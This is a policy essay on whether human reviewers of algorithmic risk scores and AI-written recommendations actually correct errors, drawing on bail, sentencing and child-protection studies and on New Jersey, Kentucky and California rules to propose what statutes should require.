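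The EU AI Act requires systems to let overseers understand their limitations and stay aware of automation bias. In this experiment, a warning about discrimination was not enough. Explaining the AI's fairness may work better. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) compared parole judgments that people made without AI, with AI, and with AI whose fairness the researchers had explained. It reports that the explanations made decisions fairer.

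The 13 professionals who were interviewed also differed from judges in seeing their role as representing their employer. When its interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the employer first. A loan officer who overrides the AI may be going against a policy the bank wants, as well as risking the criticism that a judge may fear. The professionals also complained that they got no feedback on whether their decisions or the AI's had been right, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override it.

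The experiment was artificial, since nobody got a real job or loan and the participants could not question applicants. Real recruiters can question them, and the professionals considered this their main advantage over the AI.

### Staff who can change the score

Some reviewers can change a system's inputs instead of overriding its output. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work, many of them officers who calculate risk scores before a judge sees them. In Virginia, an officer who disagrees with the recommendation a score produces can override it by giving the court a written reason. But officers also described less formal ways of influencing the result.

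One of these is to interpret the questions generously. Virginia's instrument treats defendants as employed if they work at least 20 hours a week. One officer told Riley he did not care whether a defendant declared the income for tax: "I'm no Uncle Sam, man." Another officer might count the same defendant as unemployed and produce a higher score.

Judges usually override recommendations in public, but front-line staff who change the answers entered into a tool may leave no trace. An auditor could therefore find perfect adherence in an office where staff regularly adjusted the answers until the recommendation suited them. So high recorded adherence among front-line staff is weaker evidence of deference than it would be for a judge who cannot alter the score. Riley also cites research on police who ignored predictive software's instructions on where to patrol.

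### The prosecutors who almost never disagreed

A prosecutors' office in Jinhua, China, reports far higher adherence than any of the American studies found. Chinese prosecutors decide whether to approve arrests that the police request. In the city's Wucheng district, they use an AI system called Xiaozhi, which reads the case file and rates the danger a suspect poses on 106 indicators. By July 2025 they had used it more than 7,700 times, with an adoption rate of 99.7%. These figures come from the office's own pilot report, as relayed by *“小智”上岗* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu.

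The article does not explain what counts as adoption. If it means that the prosecutor accepted the assessment, prosecutors rejected only about 23 of 7,700, so they could not have corrected more errors than that. If Xiaozhi had been wrong in just 1% of cases, or 77, at least 54 of those errors would have got through.

The figure still does not prove that prosecutors stopped thinking. The designers drew the indicators from more than 5,000 closed cases, so the system may mostly reproduce what prosecutors would have decided anyway. Before scoring a case, it also applies fixed rules to check for exceptions to arrest and then for mandatory arrest, and prosecutors are unlikely to disagree much with those results. As in Dane County, the only way to tell would be to compare prosecutors' decisions with and without the system.

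But a concern is that Xiaozhi extracts the key facts from the evidence, so a hurried prosecutor may know the evidence only from the system they are meant to review. The article says that an assessment takes 60% less time than a traditional one. It also warns that prosecutors could cite the system's advice to reduce their own responsibility, even though the official rule holds whoever handles a case accountable for it.

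### A predictor that hardly anyone used

American public defenders, by contrast, rarely used a new tool. Stevenson, whose earlier research covered Kentucky and Virginia, and four colleagues gave them software that predicted the sentences their clients would receive. The defenders had said they were interested, and a quiz showed that the software predicted sentences more accurately than they did. But they used it too little for the researchers to measure its effect on sentencing (Abrams, Collopy and colleagues, 2026, *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*).

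Interviews suggested several reasons. The defenders were reluctant to change how they worked and doubted that the software would help. Some distrusted the algorithm because it lacked information they had, even though its predictions were better than their intuition. Others had ethical concerns about its design. *Why Public Defense Should Incorporate AI Carefully* (Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found in separate interviews with 17 defenders that the risk of AI inventing false information was a common barrier to using newer systems.

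The experiment is evidence about adoption more than about review, because the defenders were not checking a decision the software had made. It shows that greater accuracy alone won't get people to consult a system. The child-protection teams used their score much more often, perhaps because its designers built it around needs the workers had expressed and it fitted into a meeting the teams already held.

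### When the system writes its own reasons

Newer systems can summarize a case and argue for a decision, whereas a risk instrument produces only a number. American judges already use them. In a survey of 112 federal judges described in The Law Reporters' *Majority of US Federal Judges Now Use Artificial Intelligence, Study Shows*, 60% used AI at least occasionally for tasks such as legal research, document review and drafting, but only 22% used it daily or weekly. PYMNTS, reporting on the same survey, notes that two judges had acknowledged the year before that their staff used AI to help draft court orders that contained errors.

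Written reasons could make review better or worse. Allegheny's tool displayed a score without its inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers who saw the inputs might have discovered the fault, since a worker who knew a family could have spotted that its history was missing. But workers might also have trusted the displayed inputs and stopped opening the original records, which contained the correct information.

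A longer output also takes longer to check. Suppose an AI-written memo makes 20 factual claims, one of which is false. A reviewer who has time to check five at random has a 25% chance of finding the false one. If the memo leaves out an important fact, checking its claims won't reveal the omission, and the reviewer has to read the file.

The memo also gives the reviewer a conclusion before they have formed their own. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging the output of an AI system that they knew was usually, but not always, right. It identifies an obstacle to oversight in people's tendency to look for support for what they already believe, and concludes that it is difficult to give such reviewers useful help. A bare score can have the same effect, but a memo also supplies the supporting arguments.

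Those arguments may consistently favour one side. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), an experiment on AI-written legal memos for prosecutors, reports that the AI defaulted to prosecution. A reviewer who reads one well-argued memo at a time would struggle to notice this tendency, because it becomes visible only across many cases.

However, explanations do not always persuade people. The AI in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, and the professionals still often overrode it. Fluent prose may be more convincing than a row of plus and minus signs, but the experiment did not compare the two.

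Some errors in AI-written text are easier to catch than errors in risk scores. Anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a cited case exists, but no one can check in advance whether a defendant will miss court. This helps only if reviewers do the checking, and courts have sanctioned lawyers for filing documents that cited cases invented by AI.

Careful review is also harder to prove when an AI can write the reasons for a decision. Wisconsin requires judges to explain what supports a sentence apart from the risk score, and a language model could write that explanation too. A judge who adopted it without reading the file would leave much the same record as one who had studied the case. The text could also protect the reviewer from blame better than a score does, because it provides a ready-made defence.

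Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman argue that the way a system presents its text may affect how critically people read it. Their essay is about Judge Newsom, a federal appeals judge who experimented with language models in two opinions. They say a better interface could have reduced some of the problems they see in his approach, including poor reproducibility.

Training can increase judges' use of AI assistants. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani judges in 118 courts to one of three groups. The first received an AI assistant and training on how to use it, the second received the assistant and general training on technology and law, and the third received only the general training. Judges trained to use the assistant were more likely to adopt it and used it more. This does not show whether such training also helps judges catch the assistant's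 mistakes, because they can use it often without reviewing its output carefully.

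## Should the law rely on an individual reviewer at all?

Green argues that lawmakers should stop treating an individual reviewer as the main protection against bad government algorithms. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to notice when it is wrong, which he says is harder than making a forecast.

He finds little help in the usual elements of "meaningful" oversight. Most judges already have authority to override, but people tend to use it badly. Explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong. Automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify the output, and it affects experts too. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on the EU AI Act, cites a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made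 when using AI.

Green argues that requiring oversight that doesn't work also does harm. It reassures people about tools they might otherwise reject, and it gives an agency's leaders someone else to blame. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for human oversight, also warns that overseers can become scapegoats.

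The evidence on judges supports part of this argument. Much of the court evidence available to Green in 2022 showed judges detaining people whom a tool recommended releasing. Those judges may have disagreed with a lenient policy, so the evidence did not prove that they predicted worse than the tool. Angelova and colleagues later allowed for differences in leniency and still found that most judges did worse than the tool. But the child-protection teams in Grimon and Mills's trial used a score well, so the claim that people cannot do this work goes too far.

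In Kentucky's courts, by contrast, the release recommendation seems to have protected judges from blame by letting them share responsibility for a lenient decision with the legislature.

### The conflicting instructions in *Loomis*

Green uses *State v. Loomis* to show how a court can persuade itself to rely on human oversight. The Wisconsin Supreme Court praised risk assessments as reliable information for sentencing but also required a written warning about their possible errors and biases. A judge who receives both messages does not know how far to trust the score.

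The court also said that a score could inform a sentence but not determine it, and it upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Green points out that there is no reason to show a judge a score that may not change any sentence, since a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them.

A score that adds a little weight changes the outcome only in close cases, where it is the deciding factor. A defender of the ruling could argue that a score can add weight without deciding the matter alone, but that distinction holds only in theory.

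### Making the agency justify the tool

Green would move the main check to before an agency starts using an algorithm. The agency would have to write a report on whether the proposed use violates basic rights, how much individual discretion the decision needs, and whether the tool is accurate, fair and transparent enough for the stakes. If the use violates basic rights, no level of accuracy would justify it.

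Green would let the algorithm make most of the decisions when they need little discretion and the tool is trustworthy. When decisions need a lot of discretion and the tool is untrustworthy, he would have people decide alone. He would do the same in mixed cases unless research shows that the algorithm improves people's decisions. He suggests testing this in experiments, first with members of the public and then with practitioners, and monitoring overrides for racial disparities after adoption.

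The agency would then publish its report and get approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires departments to get the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could instead publish their proposals and respond to public comments, as they do for new regulations.

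Dane County's trial found no detectable improvement from the PSA, so under Green's default the commissioners would have gone on deciding without it. The county instead adopted the PSA for every eligible case without waiting for the final report.

Waiting for proof can take years, since the same trial began in 2017 and its final report appeared in 2024. Laboratory experiments are quicker but resemble a courtroom less. In the meantime judges would decide without the tool, and the research from New York suggests that they make many avoidable mistakes when deciding alone. Green's proposal requires the agency to prove that the tool helps without requiring anyone to prove that unaided judges are good enough.

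A public vote usefully makes someone answerable for the choice of tool, but the public can also reject a good one. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) describes how Flint, Michigan, used a highly effective machine-learning tool to find defective water pipes. In 2018 the city dropped it under pressure from residents and went back to human judgment, which found defective pipes far less often.

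### Human involvement as an exemption

Some laws remove other protections when a human reviews the decision. Suppose two Californian lenders use the same program to assess applicants in 2027. The first lets the program decide, so the state's new privacy regulations require it to notify applicants. The second employs a reviewer who meets the legal test for human involvement, so it is exempt from this duty and related ones. If the reviewer nearly always agrees with the program, applicants to both lenders get nearly the same decisions, but only the first lender's applicants learn that a program was involved.

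The missing notice also makes the exemption hard to police, because the second lender's applicants have the most reason to complain about a careless reviewer but may not know that there was anything to review.

Critics raised a version of this objection with the California Privacy Protection Agency, which responded in *FSOR Appendix B*, a record of comments on its draft rules. The agency had narrowed the rules from systems that "substantially facilitate" human decisions to those that "substantially replace" them. Critics said the change would let businesses avoid the rules for influential systems by adding minimal human involvement, and that businesses had already used this strategy to avoid Local Law 144, New York City's law on hiring algorithms. One proposal was to expressly require that reviewers have enough time and resources.

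The California Privacy Protection Agency replied that a business cannot "self-certify" to avoid the rules, and that the duty to analyse the output already includes spending the necessary time. It told businesses worried that the test was too strict that a reviewer need not analyse "all" information. These answers make the test less lenient than the critics feared, although *Keeping an Eye on AI* notes that it is hard to test whether oversight meets a legal requirement of this kind.

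The agency also called decisions without human involvement the "higher-risk" use of the technology. The evidence on judges doesn't support that as a general rule. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city had worse results than their tool would have had, while Dane County's commissioners probably did better than the PSA's recommendations. It's hard to tell whether a reviewer reduces the risk unless someone has measured how the reviewer changes the results. Applicants need notice even when the reviewer is good, because an applicant who knows about the program can point out a false record that the reviewer would have had no reason to question.

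### Binding the decision-maker

If most overrides do harm, the law could keep the tool and limit a reviewer's power to override it. Huq suggests that a human backstop may be a form of "undue process", a term he borrows for extra procedure that does more harm than good. He cites two studies in which probation officers made risk predictions less accurate by overriding them.

Huq also points to federal sentencing. After the US Supreme Court made the sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges grew sharply, nearly doubling in some places. Some studies found that racial disparities grew too. These findings are better evidence about consistency than about accuracy. Huq acknowledges that a disparity alone does not prove a system is flawed, since that depends on what punishment is for.

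Between 2013 and 2017, Kentucky phased in a binding rule at the bail stage that released some people automatically, without a judge. To qualify, they had to face only certain nonviolent, nonsexual misdemeanor charges and score below 8 on a combined PSA scale of 2 to 12. About 21% of cases qualified. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) compared these people with defendants in the same counties who did not qualify, before and after the programme began.

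Judges had been releasing only 19.8% of the eligible group on recognizance, which means with no money to pay up front or forfeit later. The programme raised that share by about 50 percentage points. The share did not reach 100%, mainly because the court data are an imperfect guide to who was eligible. Total time in jail fell by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 points, while rearrests rose by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points. For each extra missed date, the group as a whole spent 26 fewer days in jail.

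The rule changed decisions much more than Kentucky's earlier advice had. Automatic release cut the use of money bail by 63% in the group it covered. The 2011 recommendation cut it by roughly a fifth among low- and moderate-risk defendants, based on figures in Albright's other study. The groups differ because the automatic programme covered only minor charges.

These results show that a binding rule gets a legislature or court the policy it wants, but not that the rule chose whom to release better than judges did, because it released more people sooner and more of them missed court. Among defendants who no longer had to pay money bail, Albright estimates that 4.6% of those who would otherwise have avoided rearrest were rearrested. A state has to decide whether those additional rearrests are acceptable, and here the court system decided openly instead of leaving the decision to each judge.

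Kentucky's rule also could only require release. Anyone who failed the test went to a judge, and the Kentucky Court of Justice's *Pretrial Services* page still describes a similar process. According to the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy (2020), an advocacy group, the state's Supreme Court expanded the programme in April 2020 to reduce the spread of COVID-19. A rule that automatically jailed people with high scores would be much harder to defend, because a false record could put someone in jail with nobody able to step in. Allegheny County's faulty database would have determined the outcome of many cases if workers had been unable to override the score.

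### Keeping discretion for the best reviewers

A less drastic option is to let only skilled reviewers override the algorithm. In the study by Angelova and colleagues, the 10% of judges who beat the algorithm did so on fairness as well as accuracy, so a court would lose those gains if it required every judge to follow the algorithm.

Judges who are better than the tool are hard to identify. Suppose 10 of 100 judges are better, and a court has a test that passes 80% of them and 20% of the others. Eight of the better judges will pass, along with 18 of the other 90, so more than two-thirds of the judges whom the court trusts with overrides will be worse than the tool. A real court might not have a test that good, since the study's estimates for individual judges were imprecise and a new judge has no record.

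The law could instead limit which cases get a review. Huq considers allowing reviews only for people who receive an unfavorable decision, and perhaps only for those close to the cutoff. Whether this helps depends heavily on who asks for a review. In a hypothetical benefits office, a system refuses 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrongly. Reviewers reverse 70% of the wrong refusals they see and 10% of the correct ones. If they review every refusal, they correct 35 errors and create 95. If 40 of the wrongly refused people appeal and only 100 of the correctly refused people do, reviewers correct 28 errors and create 10.

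Huq doubts that appeals would sort people so well. He expects wealth, education and social class to influence who appeals, and some people will offer false information. Those worries are reasonable, but they also apply to appeals from human decisions. The harm from a wrong reversal depends on the setting. In a benefits office, someone gets money they should not have had, whereas a bail court may release someone who commits a serious crime.

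### A human decision even if it is less accurate

Some people think a person is owed a human decision even if a machine's would be more accurate. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that whoever judges should be someone who could be judged in turn. By this standard, they write, the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. A human judge can look at a defendant and think that their places might have been reversed.

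In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez say this is a reason to keep some human judgment even if machines become better in every practical respect. They argue that mercy comes more easily to people who are open to judgment themselves, and that it is impossible to automate. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2023), Solove and Matsumi also reject the argument that human failings justify handing decisions to machines, because judging people involves emotional and moral considerations.

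Another, more practical argument is based on the right to be heard. An affected person may know facts that no database holds, and a hearing gives them a chance to present those facts. Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because of a mistake in an automated background check. No one discovered the mistake until one conscientious person looked into it.

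Huq nevertheless rejects a general right to a human decision. He thinks a hurried hearing before a powerful stranger can be more humiliating than an impersonal calculation. He also thinks mercy is no basis for a right, because nobody is entitled to it. One could answer that a defendant may be entitled to a judge who can show mercy, even if not to mercy itself. Huq would prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", made by a tool that uses sound data, meets industry standards and satisfies constitutional requirements such as due process and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) describes his aim as better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

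The bail studies suggest that a human decision often lacks what is supposed to justify it. A law that requires a human decision-maker but no hearing would allow both Kentucky's telephone calls and Utah's online decisions.

Human reasoning can disappear in the same way. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for AI to draft rulings on unemployment benefits, which would cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would sign the ruling if they agreed with it. If they disagreed, they would revise it and the agency would investigate the discrepancy. The claimant would get a written explanation signed by a person who might have done little of the reasoning and who would attract the agency's attention only by disagreeing with the AI.

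Virginia's judges showed young defendants a leniency that strict adherence to the tool would largely have ended, but they were also harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Anyone who defends human judgment because it allows mercy therefore has to accept that judges may show mercy unfairly, or explain how to prevent that.

### Giving up the scores

Critics of pretrial risk assessment object to the scores themselves. According to Green, they argue that some injustices would remain, and might get worse, even if the tools became more accurate. Courts can use a score based on past arrests, which partly reflect where police patrol, to justify jailing someone who has not been convicted. Even a reviewer who corrects every data error leaves that use of arrest records in place. Green adds that effective review could make such a tool harder to oppose by making it look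 safer.

Huq mentions a technical objection from 2019 that there is no good measure of a person's propensity to violence. Instruments predict arrests for violence instead, and the weak results from New Mexico suggest that they don't predict even those very well. If the predicted outcome is poorly defined, there is no sound standard for using either the tool or a reviewer to correct the other.

The results from Dane County give this position some support. Outcomes were not detectably worse when commissioners decided without the PSA, so the county could apparently have dropped the tool with little harm. But dropping it would not have made decisions much fairer, because commissioners without the PSA read the same criminal records and mostly made the same decisions.

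Abandoning scores therefore leaves open what judges should do instead. Illinois limited judges' options in 2023, when it became the first state to end money bail. Advocates wanted the law to contain "bright-line rules" because they no longer trusted judges to use their powers sparingly. Albright cites research that found daily jail populations fell by 16% to 18%, less than expected. Kentucky's automatic programme did use a score, but its list of eligible charges excluded more cases than the score did. Only 34% of cases involved eligible charges, while 75% had a low enough score. A rule based on charges alone might have released many of the same people.

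The objection is also stronger for bail than for any other use of a score. In Grimon and Mills's study, children had fewer injuries when teams could consult a score, and a general ban on scores would give up that benefit.

### What the disagreement turns on

Some of these positions conflict less than they seem to, because their supporters have different decisions in mind. Huq thinks machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component, which include many of the questions that trials now settle. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, who defend the criminal jury, would also leave those questions to humans. Huq disagrees with them about predictive judgments, among which he counts those made in bail and sentencing. Studies of override accuracy cannot settle this disagreement, because he asks who makes fewer mistakes while they ask who has the standing to judge.

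People who care mainly about accuracy still disagree about whether a tool is good enough to defer to. If a tool ranks defendants well, judges may have reason to defer to it about who is riskier, but not about how much risk justifies jail. A rule that binds judges to the tool would settle both questions, so the case for the rule is only as good as officials' policy on which scores justify jail.

The most open of these disputes is whether reviewers can improve. Green expects some progress, for example from asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's advice, but he doubts that training or design can fully solve the problem. He is probably right if reviewers fail because the task is too hard, but if they lack evidence or have reasons to avoid certain overrides, an employer or court can change those conditions. Albright's finding that recommendations seem to change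 the consequences judges face for their choices suggests that incentives matter, while the differences between judges in the mid-Atlantic city suggest that skill does too. The child-protection trial is the best evidence that ordinary staff can do well, but it did not vary the teams' working conditions, so a legislature cannot use it to decide which conditions to require.

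## What should a statute say if review is to correct errors?

A reviewer cannot correct a system without authority to change the outcome and some evidence besides the score, so a statute should require both. The case for most other common requirements, such as training or a minimum time per file, is weaker. The main studies of judges did not vary their working conditions, so a legislature has to rely partly on inference. It should also expect some agencies to do only the minimum needed to comply.

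### Authority to change the outcome

When a database fault lowered some families' scores in Allegheny County, hotline workers could still investigate those families only because they were free to depart from the score. But the freedom to override a score does not make the overrides accurate. Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city could also override their tool, and most of them did worse than it did.

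An agency can give reviewers full authority to override recommendations and still make lenient overrides harder than harsh ones. Allegheny's workers needed a supervisor's approval to leave a flagged family alone, and supervisors at ICE overruled some officers who wanted to release people. A statute can limit this by requiring the same approvals and paperwork whether an override is harsher or more lenient than the recommendation, but it can do little about informal pressure from a manager.

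### Evidence beyond the score

A New Jersey case shows how a reviewer can find a mistake in a score. In 2017 Jonathan Mercedes faced charges over a shooting and separate charges over heroin that police said they had found in his car. Pretrial officers prepared a PSA for each set of charges. The first rated his risk of missing court and his risk of a new arrest at 4 each. The second counted the shooting as a pending case, which raised the scores to 5 and 6. The trial judge decided that the shooting charges did not count as pending, and the state's highest court agreed in *State v. Jonathan Mercedes* (2018).

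The judge could correct this because the PSA lists its factors and New Jersey lets both the prosecutor and the defense see and argue about it. Kentucky's judges heard only "moderate" or "high" and could not have spotted the same mistake.

Evidence the tool doesn't use can also help reviewers. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Agarwal and others in which an algorithm's predictions improved radiologists' decisions on average only when the radiologists also had contextual information. In a 2017 New Jersey bail appeal, Judge Sabatino had to consider how much weight a court should give a defendant's juvenile record, which the risk scores leave out.

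More evidence does not always improve review. The weaker judges in the mid-Atlantic city reacted to facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address. The case is therefore strongest for showing reviewers the factors behind the score and the records those factors came from.

A careless agency could satisfy such a rule by attaching a 200-page file that nobody has time to read, or a summary written by the system under review. Colorado's act requires reviewers to consider primary evidence that is "available", which gives a company little reason to collect more evidence.

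### Enough time

A fixed minimum review time is hard to justify on the evidence from Kentucky and from Grimon and Mills's child-protection trial. Kentucky's few minutes by telephone look too short for anyone to check a record, but the teams in the trial also had only minutes for each family, and children had fewer injuries when the teams could consult a score. A reviewer could also meet a minimum by leaving a file open on the screen.

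It would also take a lot of judges' time. In a report covering 2022 to 2024, New Jersey Courts counted 54,633 PSAs for 2024. If each led to one decision, ten more minutes per decision would take about 9,100 hours a year, the full working time of more than five judges. The state already had 56 judicial vacancies at the start of 2024.

Taking more time also burdens defendants. New Jersey judges usually hold a detention hearing within five to seven days, which gives lawyers a chance to find evidence, but the defendant spends those days in jail. A more targeted rule would let a reviewer set the score aside, or briefly postpone the decision, when there is no time to check something important.

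### A provisional judgment before the score

People who see a score first may build their view of the case around it. A statute could require the reviewer to record a provisional decision before seeing the score, then make a final decision. On a call like Kentucky's, the officer would describe the case, write down the judge's provisional decision and only then report the risk level.

Green expects this to help somewhat. The Dane County trial and the studies of Kentucky and the mid-Atlantic city did not test it, so they cannot show whether it makes final decisions more accurate. It could backfire if judges become attached to their first answer and ignore a score that should have changed their minds.

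Even if accuracy stayed the same, the record would help show, without a randomised trial, how often reviewers would have reached the same decision alone. The score probably did not change the outcome if a reviewer's provisional and final decisions both match the recommendation, but it probably did if the reviewer switched after seeing it. This would give Colorado's regulators better evidence in their dispute over when a system influences a decision.

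If a statute requires reviewers to record a provisional decision before seeing the score, they could get around it by entering a placeholder or asking a clerk for the score beforehand. Software can hide the score until a decision is entered, but it cannot ensure that the reviewer thought about that decision. Entering the same provisional decision in every case would be a reason to examine a reviewer's work more closely.

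### Training that ends in a test

Many reviewers do not know what their tool measures or which facts determine its scores. Some of the Pennsylvania judges Pruss interviewed could not find their tool's advice on the sentencing form. In 2023 New Jersey Courts announced that a committee on the state's bail reform had recommended more training for judges, including on detention requests.

Reviewers can understand how a tool works and still miss its mistakes. Green reports that automation bias persists after training, and in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment a warning was not enough. The trial with Pakistani judges does not show that training helped them catch an AI assistant's errors.

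Angelova and colleagues make the more specific suggestion of teaching judges which facts outside the tool predict misconduct. A judge setting money bail might learn to consider what the defendant can afford. They did not test this, but they cite research on a large forecasting tournament, where measures to improve forecasts worked mainly by making them less noisy. That is encouraging because noise seems to have been the weaker judges' main problem, though the forecasters, unlike judges, had volunteered to be scored.

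If a law requires a set number of training hours, reviewers can easily meet it without learning anything. One of Pruss's judges left an online session running in the background. A better law would require reviewers to work through practice files, some of which contain errors, and then see what they missed.

### Kentucky's two words and New Jersey's written explanation

A duty to explain overrides is meant to stop people from making them on a whim. In Kentucky, a judge could meet that duty by saying only "flight risk" to the officer over the phone.

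"Flight risk" is only a conclusion. The risk level already covered the chance that the defendant would miss court, so a judge correcting it would need to point to something it had left out. Albright also notes that the court data do not record what the judge and officer discussed, so nobody reading the data later can tell whether "flight risk" referred to a fact in the police account or was what that judge always said.

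The New Jersey Revised Statutes require a judge whose release order goes against the risk assessment's recommendation to explain why in writing, in the order itself (*Notification to eligible defendant by court, conditions of release*, 2021). This rule does not cover detention orders, but another section requires written findings of fact and reasons for every detention (*Contents of pretrial detention order; temporary release*, 2023).

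| Recommendation | Judge's decision | Reasons the judge must write |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Release as recommended | None |
| Release | Release on different conditions | Explanation of the departure |
| Release | Detain | Findings of fact and reasons for detention |
| Do not release | Release | Explanation of the departure |
| Do not release | Detain | Findings of fact and reasons for detention |

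When the recommendation is to detain, a New Jersey judge has to write something whether or not they follow it, so following it saves no paperwork. When the recommendation is to release, following it is easier than rejecting it. The rules therefore never make detention the easier choice, which may offset a little of the pressure judges feel to avoid blame for a release.

The courts have enforced the duty at least once. On January 31, 2017, a month after the law took effect, a judge released a 19-year-old student charged with pointing a handgun at someone, although her PSA had led to a recommendation against release. The judge entered "N/A" in the part of the order meant for the explanation. The Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, upheld the release in *State of New Jersey v. Iyahna Baker* (2017) because a transcript showed that the judge had reasoned about the case aloud. Prosecutors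 then took the case to the Supreme Court of New Jersey, which sent it back for a written explanation in *State v. Baker* (2017).

The blank came to light because the prosecutors appealed. In a case that nobody appealed, it might well have gone unnoticed.

Reasons on the record also let a higher court separate good corrections from bad ones. In the Mercedes case, the judge had refused to detain the defendant although both PSAs recommended against release. The justices accepted the judge's correction about the pending case. But they found that the judge had wrongly treated two earlier drug convictions as one, had apparently given little weight to nine missed court dates, and should not have discounted the evidence because of doubts about an informant. They could not tell how much these points had affected the decision, so they sent the case back.

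### How well does New Jersey's rule work?

These cases show that courts can enforce the duty, but not how often judges comply with it. The section on the PSA's performance in the New Jersey Courts report compares scores with defendants' later conduct, which provides evidence about the instrument but not about judges' departures from it. For example, about 11% to 13% of released defendants with the lowest score for new arrest faced a new charge, compared with 58% to 66% of those with the highest.

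Torres, Vaughn and Williams (2025), in *Detention or Dissent*, observed 330 virtual detention hearings in one New Jersey courtroom and found that departures were common. Judges detained most defendants or released them under the strictest monitoring, including people whom the PSA rated as lower risk. Prosecutors had asked for detention in these cases, so they were probably more serious than average. Even so, a duty to explain did not stop judges from departing.

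*From Bright Plots to Blind Spots* (Rengifo, Jackson and Flores, 2021) examined 372 hearings in two of the state's courts and found at least one sign of a reduced review in 39% of them. Older defendants and most Latino defendants got a more limited assessment. *Judicial Reasonings & Decision-Making* (Ahmadirouzbahani, 2025) found that the reasons judges gave for departing differed considerably between two counties. All three studies rely on watching hearings. They cannot show whether the written orders contained an explanation, or whether the duty made departures more accurate.

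A better form might have separate boxes for two kinds of departure. In the first, a judge who thinks the score is wrong about this person would give the fact behind that view and its source. In the second, a judge who accepts the score would explain why the recommended action is too harsh or too lenient. Judges could still write boilerplate in either box, but an auditor could at least check whether the stated fact was in the file. Officials could also use the second box to see when many judges disagree with the policy, and then reconsider it.

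### Reasons for following

If a law requires reasons only for overrides, agreeing is always less work, and nobody learns why the reviewer agreed. The judges who gave longer sentences because of a calculation error in the guidelines were following the recommendation, so a duty to explain departures would not have exposed the error.

A New Jersey court rule once let judges treat a recommendation against release as enough evidence to detain a defendant. Hassan Travis, charged with an armed robbery, had the lowest possible PSA scores, 1 for missing court and 1 for new arrest, but the state's policy recommended against releasing him because of the charge. The trial judge detained him, citing the recommendation, the evidence against him and the seriousness of the crime. In 2018, the state's Supreme Court changed the rule so that a recommendation based only on the charge can no longer justify detention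 by itself, except for murder and crimes that carry a life sentence.

If judges in the mid-Atlantic city had been required to give reasons in every case, they would have written 100 explanations per 100 cases, compared with about 18 if they had to explain only overrides. Requiring reasons for overrides and for every detention, as New Jersey in effect does, would have added only about 7 explanations to those 18, because judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations to detain.

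If this rule is badly worded, a reviewer could satisfy it by writing "I agree with the assessment." The statute should say that the score and the recommendation do not count as reasons, and that the reviewer must name something else in the file. Judges could still make up their minds first and then look for a supporting fact. Some of the judges Esthappan interviewed used the scores themselves this way.

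### Protection from one-sided blame

Because reviewers have more to fear from a release that goes wrong than from a needless detention, a statute might try to make the blame for the two errors more equal. Kentucky's release recommendation is the best evidence that a law can do this, since it seems to have let judges share responsibility with the legislature. Albright also quotes a news report that New York City judges routinely said in court that they released people only "because the law forced them to."

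That kind of protection covers only decisions that follow the recommendation, so it does not protect a judge who releases someone against a recommendation to detain. A statute could bar employers and bodies that reappoint judges from penalising anyone for what one released person later did. Officials could also publish an estimate of needless detentions alongside the number of missed court dates and new arrests, so that readers see both kinds of mistake.

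Neither measure would stop a newspaper from blaming a judge, or a manager from quietly passing over a caseworker for promotion. A promise of protection might also lose its influence over time, as Kentucky's recommendation did.

### Choosing skilled reviewers

Judges with similar caseloads differ so much in skill that selecting better reviewers is attractive, but they are hard to identify. Little in the backgrounds of the mid-Atlantic city's judges predicted their skill. A study of nearly 70,000 New York City arraignments, described in Inquest by one of its authors, found that judges who had worked as prosecutors or police officers were about 4% more likely to order detention. That difference shows harshness rather than accuracy, so it is little help in choosing who should hear cases.

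Override rates are no better as a guide to reviewers' skill. In the study by Angelova and colleagues, better and weaker judges overrode the tool about equally often, although the paper also cites a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who often overrode a hiring test ended up with worse employees. An employer allowed to pick "skilled" reviewers could pick people who agree with the system. A statute should probably not require skilled reviewers until there is a reliable test of skill.

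### How to check the checkers

Most British organisations that use AI say they already check its outputs. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a survey in which 84% said they did so and 67% said they did significant checking, but these figures don't measure whether the checks caught any errors.

To find out whether review corrects errors, an auditor first needs a log. For each case, it should include the score exactly as the reviewer saw it, the recommendation, any provisional decision, the final decision, the reasons, and a code identifying the reviewer. Few laws require this much. The Colorado General Assembly's 2026 act requires companies to keep records for three years, but the examples it gives, such as version numbers and lists of changes, concern the software and not what the reviewer did.

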